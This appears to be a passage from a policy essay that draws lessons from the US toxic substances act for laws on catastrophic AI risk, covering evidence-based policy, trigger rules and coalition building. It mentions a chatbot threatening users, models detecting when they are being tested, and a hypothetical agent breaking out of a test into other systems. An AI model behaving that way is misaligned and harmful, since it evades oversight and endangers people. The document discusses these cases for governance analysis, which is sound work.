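Industry bargaining explains some of the law's weaknesses well. The House compromise produced the court procedure for new chemicals and several wording changes that would have raised the amount of proof the EPA needed. But bargaining over that compromise does not explain the "least burdensome" rule the court relied on in 1991. The EPA's comments on the Senate's much stricter 1975 bill show that the bill already contained a very similar rule.

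Disagreement about the act's purpose also helped to delay the asbestos ban. Environmental groups wanted a comprehensive system for controlling chemicals, while President Ford and most of the industry wanted a law that only filled gaps between other laws. Congress told the EPA to refer some risks to other agencies and to use its other laws where they were adequate, unless it found that using the new one was in the public interest. The budget office later relied on the gap-filling interpretation to send the asbestos problem to other agencies. Congress did not resolve the disagreement in 1976 or in the 2016 revision.

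The act named PCBs, toxic chemicals used in electrical equipment, and set dates for ending their manufacture and sale, with some exemptions. The head of the EPA had said there was "absolutely no disagreement whatsoever" that they should go. The same Congress, facing the same lobbyists, wrote a vague standard for nearly all other chemicals. PCBs also had fewer producers to object than chemicals in general, so the difference in treatment does not rule out the industry's influence.

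Asbestos complicates the comparison, because its dangers were widely known in 1976 too. Agreement on the harm did little because Congress had not written a decision about asbestos into the statute. The EPA had to win the argument again, first with the budget office and then in court. Bargaining probably made the act slow and disagreement left its purpose unclear. These two problems made each other worse, because opponents could exploit every term that Congress had left undefined.

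### Laws without a public

In 1991 the political scientist Peter May suggested another reason why a law might fail after passage. He described "policies without publics", which deal with subjects that few people besides specialists organise around, such as earthquake preparedness. Such a law may pass easily because it meets little opposition, but few people will complain if officials neglect it or legislators cut its budget. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 fits this description, since it passed with almost no opposition and its first assessment came late.

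The strongest objection is that having a public doesn't make a law work. Chemical companies, unions and environmental groups all lobbied over the toxic substances bill, and the best-organised of them wanted it weakened. A law can also create a public, such as auditors whose income depends on it or researchers who use the reports it requires.

By late 2026, frontier AI had attracted campaign groups, well-funded lobbyists and worried voters. May's idea therefore applies less to whether Congress acts than to the dull parts of the laws it passes. Few people will keep checking whether a government office has enough staff to read companies' incident reports, even if many campaign for a law on AI catastrophe.

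### Supporting the same rule for different reasons

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in the 1990s that a diverse society depends on incompletely theorised agreements, in which people accept the same rule or outcome without sharing the reasons for it. One person may want to protect an endangered plant because they believe nature has value in itself, and another because the plant might yield a medicine. Both can vote for the same protection without resolving that disagreement.

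In *Bridging the Gap*, Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied this idea to researchers who worry about AI's present harms and researchers who worry about its long-term dangers. For example, someone worried about biased hiring software and someone worried about losing control of AI might both want outsiders to be able to test AI models. California's threshold of 50 casualties relies on the same kind of agreement.

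But people who agree on a rule for different reasons may not know how to apply it to a case they did not foresee. Officials and judges need a purpose to guide them, and the legislature never chose one. The toxic substances act seems to have had this problem. Sunstein partly answers it by distinguishing agreement on particular outcomes from agreement on an abstraction whose meaning is still disputed. The PCB ban was an agreement on a particular outcome, while "unreasonable risk" was an abstraction that nearly everyone could support because it committed them to so little. If this is right, legislators who disagree about AI should write specific duties rather than broad standards.

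The most serious objection to Stix and Maas's proposal is that an agenda two groups share may leave out what one of them most needs. Almost everybody likes rules on publishing information, but a power to stop a dangerous model matters mainly to people who expect a catastrophe, so a coalition built on common ground has little reason to fight for it. That is roughly what happened in California, where SB 53 kept the safety plans of SB 1047 but not the shutdown requirement. Cooperation can still be worthwhile for people who fear a catastrophe, as long as they remember that the shared agenda covers only part of what they want.

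### Should evidence come before the law?

Some researchers and politicians want stronger evidence about AI's risks before governments impose heavy duties. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) lists several examples, including Governor Newsom's veto message and a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers. Bommasani and his colleagues wrote that the risks "should meet a high evidentiary standard" before policymakers commit themselves heavily. A good reason for this view is that lawmakers who misunderstand a danger may burden useful products and leave the real problem alone.

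In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) proposes that NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, build agreement among experts. The conference, which more than 16,000 people attended in person in 2024, could set up a year-round working group, hold debates on disputed questions and survey researchers before and after the event. The proposal is modeled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose authors reach agreement through discussion instead of voting. Where they cannot agree, they report how uncertain they are and record dissent. Governments review the summary for policymakers line by line, but the scientists can veto changes that misrepresent the science.

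Bommasani does not expect researchers to agree on how dangerous AI is, and suggests starting with narrower questions, such as which tests of AI models are reliable and which models a law should cover. The EU AI Act already requires developers of the most capable models to use tests "reflecting the state of the art", but researchers have not agreed on which tests those are, and applying the requirement needs that agreement.

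The IPCC also shows the risks of such a panel, as Bommasani acknowledges. Critics say its search for consensus led it to concentrate on expected outcomes and play down extreme ones, and extreme risks are where AI experts disagree most. An AI panel could therefore agree firmly on ordinary harms and say little about catastrophe. The IPCC is also slow, with only six full assessments in 37 years. Governments took 11 years to agree on an ozone treaty after the main scientific endorsement, and AI models change much faster than the atmosphere.

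Casper and colleagues argue that waiting for evidence favours inaction and can make the evidence harder to get. Companies hold much of the relevant information and choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed it but never published a report on what went wrong. Lawyers also advise companies not to create written records of dangers that could be used against them in court. Evidence about the past can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded.

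Casper and colleagues base their solution on a distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, and process regulation, which governs how they go about it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement for nutrition labels is procedural. They accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but they see it as a reason to adopt process rules, which produce the missing evidence at a fairly low cost. They list 15 such measures, including registration of models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, as of February 2025 the EU had fully adopted nine of these and the United States one, a government institute to study AI.

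The claim that all 15 measures are neutral between different risks is overstated. A rule about documenting shutdown procedures is mainly useful to someone who fears losing control of a model, while labels on AI-generated content mainly help against deception. Lawmakers who require incident reports must also decide what counts as an incident, which depends partly on the harms they expect.

The toxic substances act raises a harder objection, because Congress also intended it to produce evidence. When Ford signed it, he said its testing and reporting rules would greatly improve understanding of chemicals. Nearly half a century later, according to Rothschild, nobody had tested the vast majority of the chemicals Americans encounter. One reason is that the EPA generally needed evidence before it could demand more. To require a test, it had to find that existing data were inadequate, and that the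 chemical either might pose an unreasonable risk or was one people were exposed to in large amounts.

An AI law can avoid this trap by making duties automatic, as California's does with its computing-power threshold. No official has to show that a model is dangerous before its developer must report. Computing power is a poor measure of risk, but using it only to determine who must file a report does much less damage than using it to determine who may release a product. Casper and colleagues defend such thresholds for the same reason.

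The two sides agree more than their rhetoric suggests. Bommasani was also a lead author on California's 2025 expert report, which recommended several of the measures on Casper and colleagues' list. The remaining dispute is mostly over whether governments should already be able to block or suspend a model. More reports may not settle this, because people who agree on what a test found can still disagree about how much risk is acceptable.

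### Rules that wait for a trigger

Lawmakers who disagree about when AI will become dangerous could pass a rule that takes effect only if a stated capability appears or a stated incident occurs. Suppose the rule would cost industry $1 billion once triggered. A sceptic who sees a 2% chance of that happening would put the expected cost at $20 million, while a worried colleague who sees a 50% chance would put it at $500 million. The sceptic can accept the rule because she thinks it will probably never apply, and her colleague can support it because he sees an even chance that it will.

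Large AI developers already use triggers of this kind in their safety policies. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes a public registry where developers, cloud companies and government agencies would file plans for particular emergencies. Each plan would state what would trigger action, what the organisation would do and what resources it had set aside. An organisation that failed to act on its plan could lose a bond. The registry would be voluntary or tied to incentives rather than a law with automatic duties, but it would have to solve some of the same problems.

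The parties still have to agree on what to measure, what result is high enough, who decides whether a model has reached it, and what happens next. They also have to accept the remedy in principle, because someone who thinks a pause would hand victory to China will not vote for a pause that starts later.

Choosing a trigger is difficult even when everyone is sincere. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 models are dangerous, and a test catches 90% of the dangerous ones but wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. It flags 45 dangerous models and 95 safe ones, so about two-thirds of its alarms are false. Mengesha warns that false alarms weaken a system's credibility and create pressure to relax it, while missed dangers let harm build up. Missed dangers are a particular worry with AI because models can sometimes detect when they are being tested.

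Incidents are easier to verify than capabilities, but a rule triggered by a catastrophe comes too late, so the trigger would have to be a smaller event that resembles the beginning of one. If Congress had passed a law in 2025 that took effect the first time an AI agent broke out of a test and into another company's systems, it would have applied by July 2026, and nobody would have had to persuade Congress during the August recess. But such a law might not have won a majority in 2025, since its opponents would have understood that the event might well happen.

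A vague trigger achieves much less. "Unreasonable risk" was also a condition for action, and it moved the argument from Congress to the agency and the courts. A condition such as "imminent catastrophic risk" could do the same unless the law also specifies what evidence is enough.

### Drafting early or building recognition early

Before a policy window opens, someone who wants a law on catastrophic AI risk can spend their time writing a bill or persuading people that the danger is real. No study has measured which works better, but a hypothetical example shows how they interact. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a window opens in the next few years, and a bill has a 40% chance of passing during that window if a good draft exists and a 10% chance if not. The chance of a law is then 3% without a draft and 12% with one. A campaign that raises the chance of a window from 30% to 45% adds 1.5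 percentage points to the chance of a law without a draft and 6 points with one.

In this example each kind of work makes the other more valuable. Drafting also has the practical advantage that a few experts can do it without changing the public's mind. But its benefits may come slowly. Sponsors of the oil spill bill waited 15 years, and drafting would have achieved nothing if no favourable period had come.

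Recognizing a problem matters more after a law has passed, because voters and legislators who understand a danger are more likely to defend the budget of the agency that handles it. Recognition can also backfire, as with the members of Congress who take very powerful AI seriously but mainly fear losing to China. Campaigners therefore need people to accept a particular account of the danger, which is harder than getting them to pay attention.

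The greatest risk of drafting early is that lawmakers adopt an unsuitable remedy and keep it. Nixon's bill shaped all the main bills that followed, and Congress didn't revise the resulting act for 40 years. A threshold for AI models could become obsolete within a few years. Perry and Uuk cite earlier research that found attempts to make laws future-proof tend to fail. They suggest that the order of policies may also matter, since a modest law creating an advisory body could make better laws possible later.

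Lawmakers can limit the damage by letting an agency update technical thresholds or by giving the law an expiry date. But an agency can weaken a threshold as easily as improve it, and an expiry date gives opponents another chance to end the law. Preemption makes a mistake more harmful, because states can't try something different while Congress decides whether to correct it. Under the revised chemicals act, a federal finding that a substance poses no unreasonable risk can prevent states from restricting it, even if the federal analysis was poor.
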